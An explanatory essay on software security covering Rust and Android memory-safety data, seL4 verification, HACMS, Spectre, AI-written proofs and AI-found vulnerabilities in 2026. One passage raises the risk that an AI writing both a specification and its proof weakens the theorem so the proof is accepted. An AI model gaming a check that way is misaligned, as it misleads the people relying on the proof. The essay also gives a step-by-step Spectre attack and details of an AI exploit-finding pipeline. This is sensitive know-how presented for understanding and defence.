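Nearly every Rust program uses Rust's standard library, which has many unsafe blocks underneath its safe routines. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found there with an AI scanner. Some let a program with no unsafe code of its own break memory safety. In one recurring pattern, the library relied on a user-supplied routine to behave correctly.

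The Rust compiler has had memory-safety bugs too. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains one that came to light in October 2026. The compiler let a program store a short-lived reference in a place reserved for long-lived data, and the program could then read freed memory. In December, Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), a study of AI methods for finding logic errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one result was a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory.

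The Rust project says that exploiting the 11-year-old hole takes deliberately malicious code. That makes it a small problem for Android, whose programmers aren't trying to write such code. It would be a bigger problem for a company that runs strangers' Rust code and relies on the compiler to keep that code harmless.

Counts of such reports are hard to compare with counts for C. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, explains that Rust developers generally consider a library faulty if any safe program could make it corrupt memory, even if no real program does. C developers would usually blame the program that misused the library.

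### Writing new code safely and leaving the old code alone

Google worked on making Rust and Android's existing C and C++ call each other safely, so that programmers could write new parts in Rust beside the old ones. It decided that translating the old code into Rust was mostly unnecessary. Up to 2022, Google's own programmers were adding far more C++ to Android than Rust. By 2024 the two were about level, and in the first nine months of 2025 Rust was slightly ahead. These comparisons use additions minus deletions, so the amount of C++ was still growing.

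It may seem that this should barely help for years, since most of the code stays unsafe. It helps sooner because people keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code. Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden memory-safety flaws, and searchers remove half of whatever is left every 2.5 years, which is about 24 percent a year. If programmers add about 240 new flaws a year, the total never moves. If they add none, 500 flaws are left after 2.5 years and 250 after five. After six years the number is

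1,000 × 0.5^(6/2.5) ≈ 190,

or 19 percent of the original total, although nobody has rewritten the old code.

No real team can switch to a memory-safe language all at once. If programmers add 200 flaws in the first year, then 160, 120, 80, 40 and none over the next five, about 420 are left after six years. That is still a large drop, even though the team changed only how it writes new code.

Google ran a simulation along these lines, in which the code doubled in size every six years and the switch to memory-safe languages took ten years. The number of memory-safety flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing, because the remaining unsafe code was getting older on average and people had searched more of it for flaws.

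The same reasoning explains why Google prefers writing new code in Rust to rewriting old code. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, so rewriting it prevents far fewer flaws per hour of work. Old code that handles risky data can be an exception. The Chromium browser project, for example, has replaced its parsers for PNG images and web fonts, which have to read whatever a website sends.

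### How long vulnerabilities live

Google's simulation assumed that flaws last 2.5 years on average, which implies a half-life of about 1.7 years. The two measures are easy to confuse, but in exponential decay the half-life is only about 69 percent of the average lifetime, because a few long-lived flaws pull the average up.

The best independent measurement, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), gives a slower rate. It covers 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. The paper estimates when each flaw appeared by averaging the dates when programmers wrote the lines around its fix. The estimate for any one flaw can be off by years, but the errors largely cancel in the average. For 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, the method overstated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

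They found an average lifetime of 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and an exponential curve fitted about 98 percent of the data well. The three assumptions give quite different results if nobody adds new flaws:

| Assumption | Half-life | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2.5 years | 44% | 19% | 6% |
| Google's simulation | 1.7 years | 30% | 9% | 2% |
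| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 2.9 years | 48% | 23% | 9% |

The average also varies between projects, from about two years for Chromium to almost nine for the network tool tcpdump. Google's choice of 2.5 years is reasonable if Android resembles Chromium, but vulnerabilities would probably decline more slowly in a smaller project with fewer people searching for them.

Google cites this study as confirming that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, but the fitted curve supports a weaker claim. It implies that developers fix only about 22 percent of flaws within a year of writing them, and that half remain after almost three years.

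The study can count only flaws that somebody has found and fixed. Two of the five longest-lived flaws in its best-documented data had been in Linux's USB drivers for more than 13 years. A testing tool found a batch of flaws in those drivers in 2017 and another batch when its developers resumed work in 2019. If better tools keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, the old code contains more flaws than the curve suggests. Exponential models also fitted the OpenBSD record badly, which is another reason not to trust the curve for the oldest code.

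Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed was rising by about 43 days a year. They think programmers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, which is the problem Android was trying to escape. The average age could also rise if new flaws were getting scarce, but then the share of young flaws should have fallen and changed the shape of the age distribution, which had not happened.

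### Android's decline was faster than decay alone

Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and extrapolated to 36 for the full year. On that estimate, the 2024 count was 16 percent of the 2019 count.

This decline is surprisingly fast. If programmers had added no new flaws, 25 percent would remain after five years at a half-life of 2.5 years, or 30 percent at the rate in the open-source study. Google's shorter assumed half-life would leave 14 percent, close to what happened, but its programmers were still adding plenty of C++ during those years. Something else probably helped, and Google suggests it was its parallel work to make the existing C and C++ safer. A change in how hard people searched for flaws could also have raised or lowered the count, but Google gives no figures for that.

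### The 2025 figures

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also reported that in 2025 engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review, where other engineers check a change before accepting it, and needed about 20 percent fewer revisions.

The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain the gap. But the changes weren't randomly assigned to a language. Rust changes are more likely to be to new components, while many C++ changes are to old code that few people fully understand, and changes to such code would go wrong more often in any language. Google also published the withdrawal rates without a scale, so outsiders can see the ratio but not how often either kind of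 change is withdrawn.

This result matters even if the true advantage is zero, because vendors had rejected strong protections for C as too slow, and a protection that takes programmers no extra time is much easier to adopt. Sometimes it saves computing time as well. Chromium's QR code generator ran 20 times faster once a Rust version made its sandbox unnecessary.

Vander Stoep puts the density of memory-safety flaws at about 0.2 per million lines of Rust and about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in five million lines, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.1 per million.

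Android's Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If, pessimistically, all of it was one year old, searchers working at the pace in the open-source study would have found about a fifth of the flaws they will eventually find. Together with the allowance for chance, this raises the density to about 5 flaws per million lines, still around 200 times lower than Google's figure for C and C++.

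The figure of 1,000 is harder to check. Android has more C and C++ than Rust, so at that density it would have had well over 5,000 memory-safety flaws, and publishing them at the 2019 rate would take more than 22 years. Google's number therefore probably includes many flaws that engineers caught before release. Published flaws in other programs give much lower densities, such as about 46 per million lines for Firefox. But if only published flaws counted, the density for Android's Rust would be zero, because its one flaw never reached a public release.

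If the 200,000 lines in unsafe blocks were as flawed as Google says C and C++ are, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. People should have found dozens of these, but they had found only one. Vander Stoep suggests that reviewers give these blocks extra scrutiny, and that programmers keep them small enough to reason about separately.

Google measured all of this itself and has promoted Rust for years, including with a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation, so it had good reason to present the numbers favorably. But exaggeration could hardly explain a gap this large, and the decline in published memory-safety flaws doesn't depend on Google's internal data.

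### The near miss

The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. An unsafe block relied on an incorrect bounds check, which allowed a buffer overflow. Google rated the flaw, CVE-2025-48530, critical because an attacker who combined it with other bugs might have been able to run code on a phone without its owner doing anything.

Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped the attack. It surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may read or write. The overflow ran into a guard page and crashed the program before damaging other data. These crashes helped Google's engineers find the flaw, but the crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down.

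Sources disagree about who was at risk. In August 2025, heise online's *Patchday* reported that the flaw affected Android 16, which was already on people's phones. Vander Stoep wrote in November that the flaw never reached a public release. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the affected version as "16-next", which fits his account better.

Android's experience is a good argument for keeping mitigations. In 2024 Google expected to rely on them less as it wrote more code in memory-safe languages. A year later one of them, the Scudo memory allocator, kept Android's first memory-safety flaw in Rust from being exploitable. Scudo is Android's default allocator, but phone makers can still choose another. Google is working with them to make Scudo mandatory.

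### Shares, counts and the 2026 updates

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell steeply, from 223 in 2019 to 36 in 2024. Their share of all flaws fell from 76 to 24 percent, but this exaggerates the improvement because other flaws also became more common, rising from about 70 to about 114. If other flaws had stayed at 70, the share in 2024 would have been 34 percent.

Rust does little about many of those other flaws. As Kobzol points out, a programmer in any language can forget to restrict an administrator page to administrators. But according to Google, memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe and easier to attack remotely, so removing one probably reduces the danger more than removing an average flaw does.

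Vander Stoep gives the share for 2025 but no count, and the total number of fixes varies a lot from month to month. CyberScoop lists 62 fixes in Android's April 2025 update, 34 in June's and none in July's. The swings in 2026 have been larger. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) was followed a month later by *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026).

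The share for 2025 appears to be the latest that Google has published, so people outside the company can't easily tell whether the decline continued. Even a low share wouldn't settle the question, because if only 17 percent of November's 216 flaws were memory-safety flaws, that month alone would have matched the estimated number for all of 2024. More searching for flaws could cause such a jump without any change in the quality of the code.

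Android still has memory corruption bugs. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) counts 85 fixes in the December update, including one for a video decoder that could write outside its memory and one for a flaw in the software for carrier calls that could corrupt memory. Arntz (2026), in *Android 17 update fixes flaws that require no user interaction*, describes three serious flaws fixed in that update that could let attackers run code on a phone without its owner tapping anything. Google had no reports of attacks using any of the 85 flaws.

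### Why the old code still needs patches

Android's switch to Rust is a way to eliminate a whole class of bugs, but Google introduced it one component at a time. Web developers made a similar change when they adopted parameterized database queries, which keep a user's text from running as a command. Neither change repairs existing code.

Each old flaw goes away only when somebody finds and patches it, although the word "decay" makes the decline sound automatic. If Google had stopped fixing its C and C++ code in 2019, the old flaws would still be there for attackers to find, no matter how much Rust it had added since.

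Because of Rust, patching can now shrink Android's pool of vulnerabilities instead of only holding it steady. Schell's treadmill existed because finding every vulnerability was difficult and developers kept introducing new ones. Android has mostly dealt with the second problem.

Fil-C, a compiler that Sarnacki describes, may offer a faster way to protect old C and C++ code that nobody wants to rewrite. It translates the code into programs that stop whenever they try to use memory they shouldn't. But it checks memory use while the program runs, and such checks made earlier tools of this kind too slow for wide use.

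Without something like that, the old flaws will take a long time to run out. Even if Android's programmers stopped adding unsafe code today, a half-life of 2.5 years means it would take about 13 years to go from 36 memory-safety flaws a year to one.

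## The verified kernel seL4 and the limits that Spectre exposed

Rust's compiler rules out most memory corruption, but it can't check whether a program does what its designers intended. Formal verification can prove that it does, if someone first writes down precisely what the program should do. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving correct in July 2009.

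A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a bug there can expose everything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs. That leaves 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, compared with tens of millions of lines in Linux. seL4 is close to the small, provable core that Schell and colleagues asked for in 1973.

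Programs on seL4 need a capability for almost everything they do. A capability is a token that identifies one object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The kernel keeps these tokens so that programs can't forge them. For example, a program can't stop another program without a capability for that program.

### How the proof connects the specification to the C code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code that runs.

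The team then proved refinement between the levels, which means that everything the lower level can do is something the upper level allows. Suppose the specification treats the programs waiting for the processor as a simple list. The C code stores them as a chain of records, each pointing to the next and the previous one. Call the abstract state *σ* and the C state *s*, and write R(*σ*, *s*) when following the pointers visits exactly the programs on the list, in order. For every operation, the proof has to show this:

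If R(*σ*, *s*) holds and the C code can move from *s* to *s′*, the specification allows a move from *σ* to some *σ′* for which R(*σ′*, *s′*) holds.

If the two levels match at the start, they still match after one step, and so after any number of steps. The team proved this once between the abstract and executable specifications and once between the executable specification and the C code. Together, the two proofs link the C code to the abstract specification.

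Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every request to the kernel. For example, every backward pointer in a chain must lead to the right record. Removing a record briefly breaks this invariant, so the proof has to show that the code restores it and that nothing else in the kernel can damage the chain. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement step.

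The proof places no limits on what user programs do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code. The proof uncovered 144 more, so ordinary use had found only a tenth of the known bugs. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misread specifications or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created vulnerabilities. The kernel was young and had few users, so longer use would have found more of them. Still, the proof gave an actual count of bugs that use had missed, whereas the OpenBSD researchers had to estimate how many flaws remained by extending a curve.

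### Integrity, confidentiality and machine code

A specification can itself allow insecure behavior, so the team then proved two security properties of seL4's specification. Integrity means that no program can change data unless the system's access policy permits it. Confidentiality means that no program can learn anything about another without permission.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that proving integrity for seL4 took 7.4 person-months, while proving confidentiality took 40.7. Integrity took less work because refinement, the proof that the C code obeys the specification, automatically carries that property down to the code. Refinement alone doesn't preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the kernel use any free block of memory. C code that picks block 1 when a secret bit is 0 and block 2 when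 it is 1 obeys the specification, but anyone who sees which block it picked learns the bit. The team therefore had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices, and then update the earlier proofs to match.

Other researchers joined the team and used an automatic tool to check the compiled machine code against the C code. On processors the tool supports, users no longer have to trust the compiler.

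| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the C code matches them | 11 |
| Proving a faster path for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Checking the machine code | 2 |

The seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines in 2009, or 23 for every line of C. By 2014, the specifications and proofs together had reached 480,000 lines. People wrote most of these lines, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified every step.

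The team expected a second kernel of this kind to need only 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, or about $127 per line of code. Certification at a high level that requires no proof about the code costs about $1,000 per line, by an industry rule of thumb. (The 2009 article gave $10,000, which the team later corrected as a typing error.) The $127 is a forecast by people who wanted others to adopt their method. Even at that rate, verifying five million lines, about as much Rust as Android has, would take roughly 3,400 person-years.

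The effort required could be higher or lower, depending on how the software is built. A microkernel's parts depend heavily on each other, so a new feature can disturb many invariants. One change to seL4 affected less than 5 percent of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify, while a simpler feature took a day to write and under a week to re-verify. In return, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which is as close as anyone has come to getting off Schell's treadmill.

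The kernel is also fast. Sending a message takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on a similar unverified kernel. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles who tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s made it about ten times slower to keep the proof manageable, and finished only a fifth of the proofs.

### What the proof takes for granted

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions:

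- The hand-written assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it for Arm processors.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
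- Information leaks only through channels that the model includes. This one applies to confidentiality alone.

Part of the argument about the kernel's view of its own memory is also informal, so someone could have missed something. The guarantees vary by platform, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* shows.

The foundation states that the last assumption on the list is false. The confidentiality proof covers information that the kernel stores, but a program can also learn information by measuring how long operations take. This gap was publicly known before 2018, though few people knew how much an attacker could do with it.

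### The Orange Book and the VAX kernel

Governments had tried to create a market for this kind of assurance long before seL4. A1, the top class in the Orange Book, required a formal specification and proofs about the design, but not the code. Hardly any vendors tried for the highest ratings. Cryptosmith, whose author worked on an A1 project, reports that only a tiny fraction of security vendors sought such evaluations at all. He also repeats a story, which he calls hearsay, that BLACKER, a system for protecting military network traffic, passed its A1 evaluation even though it was judged unsafe to deploy. Secrecy makes the story hard to check.

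Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX machines, aiming for an A1 security rating. Paul Karger, who had helped break into Multics, was one of the designers. The kernel worked, and outside users were testing it when Digital canceled the project in 1990 because it expected too few sales. The cancellation is evidence about demand, but it is little evidence about whether the kernel was secure. Customers notice missing features immediately, but they can't easily see that a product has fewer flaws.

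### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. The program paid teams to improve existing vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

A red team of professional attackers first tested the original vehicles. The team had six weeks, the documentation and all the source code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter's systems within an hour.

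The engineers then rebuilt the software in stages, and the red team attacked it again after each one. After the first stage, the team had another six weeks with the quadcopter's source code and could not break in. In the second stage, seL4 ran on the computer that communicated with the ground and divided it into two compartments, one for the critical software and the other for Linux and a camera program.

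This time the engineers gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux compartment, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The red team wrecked the camera program but could not escape the compartment or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but never affected the aircraft's safe operation.

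Most of the software on these aircraft was not verified the way seL4 was. New code eventually replaced all of the quadcopter's software and most of the helicopter's, but engineers wrote much of it in Ivory, a language that prevents memory corruption without proving that a program does the right thing. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no such proof, and the network code was ordinary C. The design relied on seL4 to isolate these parts, so that a flaw in the camera program would not affect the others. The tests best support this isolation, which also let Boeing's own engineers, who were not verification experts, do most of the rebuilding.

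The red team's failure to get in is weaker evidence than its earlier successes. Six weeks is short compared with the time a hostile state can spend, and the rules excluded radio jamming, physical access and attacks on the hardware. But the attackers had the source code and an administrator account, which partly makes up for these limits.

The builders and the attackers also summed up the results differently. Cofer and colleagues, who built the aircraft software, wrote that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts Cofer's group had re-engineered. Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, praised the systems' "unprecedented level of security" in *The Fracture Project* (2017) but reported that vulnerabilities remained. One let an aircraft leave the area it was supposed to stay in. Another made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modeled how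 fast it could brake.

Draper attributed both failures to specifications that didn't match what people wanted, so Cofer and colleagues may have counted only flaws in the code. That distinction matters to an engineer deciding what to fix, but not to the aircraft's owner, because the aircraft flew out of bounds either way.

### Bugs at the edges

Other verified software has shown the same pattern, with bugs appearing outside the verified part. Researchers led by John Regehr built Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random programs, and in 2011 reported 325 bugs in various C compilers. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. Fisher and colleagues explain that these few were in a part the proof did not yet cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, Csmith found no case in which the verified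 part produced wrong code.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent with each other. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code between the verified program and the operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The bugs could crash servers or return wrong answers even though the proofs were still valid.

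Verification also makes flaws easier to find, because engineers can see from its list of assumptions which parts still need testing. Attackers can use the same list, but they have to search ordinary software for flaws anyway.

### How Spectre works

In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that undermined a hardware assumption behind nearly every software defense. Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor hundreds of cycles. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and continues on the correct path. Engineers had assumed that the discarded work had no lasting effects.

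Suppose a program checks a position before reading a letter of a user's name, and then uses that letter to look something up in a table:

```c
if (i < length) {
    c = name[i];
    t = table[c * 512];
}
```

An attacker who can choose `i` and run code on the same machine can use Spectre like this:

1. The attacker calls the routine many times with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
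2. The attacker then supplies a position far beyond the name, where a secret byte is stored, and arranges for `length` to be slow to fetch.
3. While it waits for `length`, the processor guesses that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte, say 83, and loads table entry 83 into its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
4. `length` arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the results. Entry 83 stays in the cache.
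5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 is much faster than the others, so the secret byte was 83.

The program has no bug in the usual sense, because its check is correct and the processor eventually enforces it. A memory-safe language like Rust doesn't prevent the leak, because its compiler inserts the same kind of check. A proof about the C code doesn't prevent it either if the proof's model of the processor omits the cache and speculative execution.

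Meltdown exploited a narrower mistake. According to *PerSpectron (2026)*, the affected processors were late to check whether a program was allowed to read an address. A program could therefore speculatively read kernel memory and leave a trace of it in the cache before the processor raised an error.

Spectre and Meltdown did not refute any theorem about seL4. Speculative execution doesn't change the data that programs see, so the correctness and integrity proofs remain valid, and the confidentiality proof had never covered timing. But seL4 still needed a workaround for Meltdown on affected Intel processors, as Linux and Windows did.

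### Why no single patch removed Spectre

Operating systems could block Meltdown by hiding nearly all kernel memory while ordinary programs run, and manufacturers fixed the flaw in later processors. Spectre was much harder to fix because it exploits guessing itself, which processors need for speed. Processors guess in several ways, and an enormous amount of existing software contains code that an attacker could misuse.

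Programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait until a check is complete, but somebody has to find every place that needs one. Inserting it everywhere would slow programs down badly. These fixes therefore work like patches, one place or one kind of guess at a time, and researchers have kept finding others:

| Year | Attack | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpectreRSB | Misleads the processor about where a routine will return to |
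| 2018 | Foreshadow | Reads secrets from an Intel processor's cache, including data in its most protected areas |
| 2019 | ZombieLoad and RIDL | Read data passing through internal buffers in Intel processors |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Gets around a widely used software defense against Spectre |
| 2023 | Inception | Plants false guesses during speculation itself, on AMD processors |
| 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Gets around Intel's hardware defenses against Spectre |
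| 2025 | VMScape | Lets a rented virtual machine read secrets from the software that hosts it |

Web browsers were especially exposed to Spectre because they run code from any site a person visits. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service (2026)* recounts how browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages and moved toward running different sites in separate processes. Digital's engineers had made the clocks on their VAX kernel less precise for the same reason around 1990. A less precise clock makes differences in speed harder to measure but doesn't remove them, and the 2026 paper also describes how to leak data from cloud computers using remote timers.

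Spectre can also weaken other defenses. One attack reviewed in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* used speculation in Chrome's JavaScript engine to leak the secret tags that memory tagging depends on.

Researchers were still designing defenses against Spectre in 2026. *dfence (2026)* combines hardware and software changes so that processors wait only where they need to. *Triosecuris (2026)* presents a formally proven defense against attacks that misdirect a program's jumps during speculation. Proof can therefore address Spectre once researchers include speculation in the model, but it could not have ruled out a leak that nobody had thought to model.

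Spectre seems to have done little harm so far. An attacker usually has to run code on the victim's machine, the attack often leaks data slowly, and most attackers have easier methods, such as exploiting unpatched software. The long list of variants is therefore a poor measure of damage, though a cloud company that rents the same processor to competing customers has more reason to worry.

### What the seL4 team did about timing

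Members of the seL4 team were studying timing leaks well before Spectre, and in 2014 they published measurements of several defenses on seL4. In 2019 they and their colleagues proposed "time protection," in which the operating system would keep one program from affecting another's timing, much as it already gives each program its own memory.

The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of any cache that the groups would otherwise share at the same time. When the processor switches from one group to another, the kernel clears the small caches and the processor's records of past guesses. It also makes every switch take the same time, since the time needed for clearing could reveal information.

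This works only if the processor lets the kernel clear everything, and the processors the team tested did not. Team members later helped other researchers add an instruction for this purpose to an open processor design. Time protection also separates programs only if the kernel has put them in different groups, so it cannot separate two websites that a browser runs inside one process.

Researchers have begun working out how to prove that time protection is effective, but seL4's official list of assumptions still excludes timing. A proof needs an accurate description of the state the hardware retains, and manufacturers don't usually publish one, so the obstacle is largely outside the researchers' control.

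### The price of an AI-written proof

AI systems are well suited to writing proofs because a computer can check the result. *IsabeLLM (2026)* describes a typical arrangement, in which a language model writes a proof and Isabelle checks it. If a step fails, an automatic search tool tries to fill the gap, and any remaining errors go back to the model for another attempt. A wrong proof costs money, but Isabelle rejects it without anyone having to read it. The curl team had no such checker for AI-written vulnerability reports.

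Results on seL4 itself were mixed in early 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification (2026)*, from March, gave language models a representative seL4 theorem, and their proofs failed even after several rounds of correction. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification (2026)* found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than systems built specifically for proofs. Models have improved since then, so the failures in March are weak evidence of what they could do by the end of the year.

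The clearest cost estimate is also from July. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree (2026)* puts the full seL4 proof at 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals, the small statements that make it up. At $12.60 each, the average cost reported for one AI system on benchmark problems, the total is $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

That is not much cheaper than human labor. The cost per line that Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 implies about $139,000 per person-year, so the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 cost about $1.5 million, or a little over $2 million in 2026 money. AI would probably be much faster, since thousands of agents can work on separate goals at once. It would also get around the shortage of formal-methods experts, who numbered under 5,000 worldwide according to a 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues.

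The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the AI eventually proves every goal and that seL4's goals are about as hard as benchmark problems. It also leaves out the work of finding the invariants needed to state those goals, which people had already done and which was most of the work in the first refinement step. On the other hand, the paper's purpose was to reduce the cost of such systems, and AI prices tend to fall. By late 2026 the true cost was probably below the July estimate, but nobody seems to have published a new estimate for a whole kernel.

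### Deciding what to prove

Deciding what to prove is no easier when proofs take less work. Isabelle can reject a wrong proof, but it can't detect that the theorem is the wrong one to prove. Fisher and colleagues point out that some goals are much easier to state than others. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves like the program it was given. Nobody can describe a correct microkernel that briefly, and seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. It is about a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, so it is easier to review, but reviewers can still miss a mistake.

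The seL4 team checked its specification for errors in two ways. It ran real programs on a prototype of the design before finishing the proof, and it proved short, readable properties of the long specification. The proof of one such property, integrity, would have failed if the specification had let one program overwrite another's data. These proofs can catch only errors that violate a property somebody thought to state.

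AI adds a new risk if the same system writes both the specification and the proof. Weakening the theorem is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted, so people have to read the specification even if they never read the proof. HACMS had a similar problem with human engineers. Draper found that those who weren't experts could overestimate what the tools guaranteed and build an insecure system as a result.

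Even a goal that fits in one sentence can be hard to specify formally. Everyone involved knew that the aircraft should stay inside its permitted area, but it left while still satisfying the formal specification. Vaguer goals are harder to specify, and it is disputed whether anyone could write a specification for an aligned AI. In ordinary software, engineers have had the most success with narrow properties that they can state exactly, such as keeping a camera program from writing to the memory of the flight controls.

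## The surge of AI-found vulnerabilities in 2026

Before 2026, researchers could not test whether software flaws run out by multiplying the amount of searching. AI models made something close to that possible. In 2026, software companies, security firms and volunteers used them to search decades of old code, and the number of published vulnerabilities about doubled from the year before. Nobody planned this as an experiment, so it has no comparison group and the records are messy, but it is the largest test so far of whether flaws run out.

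### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had models this strong. That head start may have been short, because the UK AI Security Institute soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well in its hacking tests.

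Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how Anthropic's own team searched for flaws:

1. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Separate copies of the model each took one file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess.
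4. Another copy read the resulting reports and threw out flaws that were real but trivial.

The instructions were little more than a request to find a vulnerability. The larger advance was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. So attacks can get easier even while defenders are removing flaws at record speed.

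### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

One of the first flaws Anthropic described was in OpenBSD, and its details show why people had missed it. TCP, the internet's standard method for delivering data reliably, numbers every byte. The receiving machine reports which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. When a new report comes in, OpenBSD deletes any gaps that have been filled and adds any new gap to the end of the list.

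OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, an omission that was normally harmless. Its code for updating the list of gaps also had a bug. If one report deleted the only gap and added a new one, OpenBSD wrote through a pointer that no longer pointed to anything, and the machine crashed. This seemed impossible to trigger, because the start of the range would have to be both below the gap and above every byte reported so far.

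But the numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting and checking the sign of the result. If an attacker chose a start about 2³¹ away from the real data, both subtractions overflowed and OpenBSD treated both conditions as true. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way.

Anthropic found the flaw through about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be.

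OpenBSD added this code in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins, so the flaw survived almost all of their study and twenty more years of careful maintenance. This is only weak evidence against the depletion hypothesis, because a slow decline leaves some flaws undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about 42 of the old flaws were still hidden in 2005, and the discovery rate had been halving about every seven years. Three more halvings would leave about five in 2026. The several dozen other findings would be harder to explain if most were vulnerabilities in code from 1998, but much of OpenBSD is newer.

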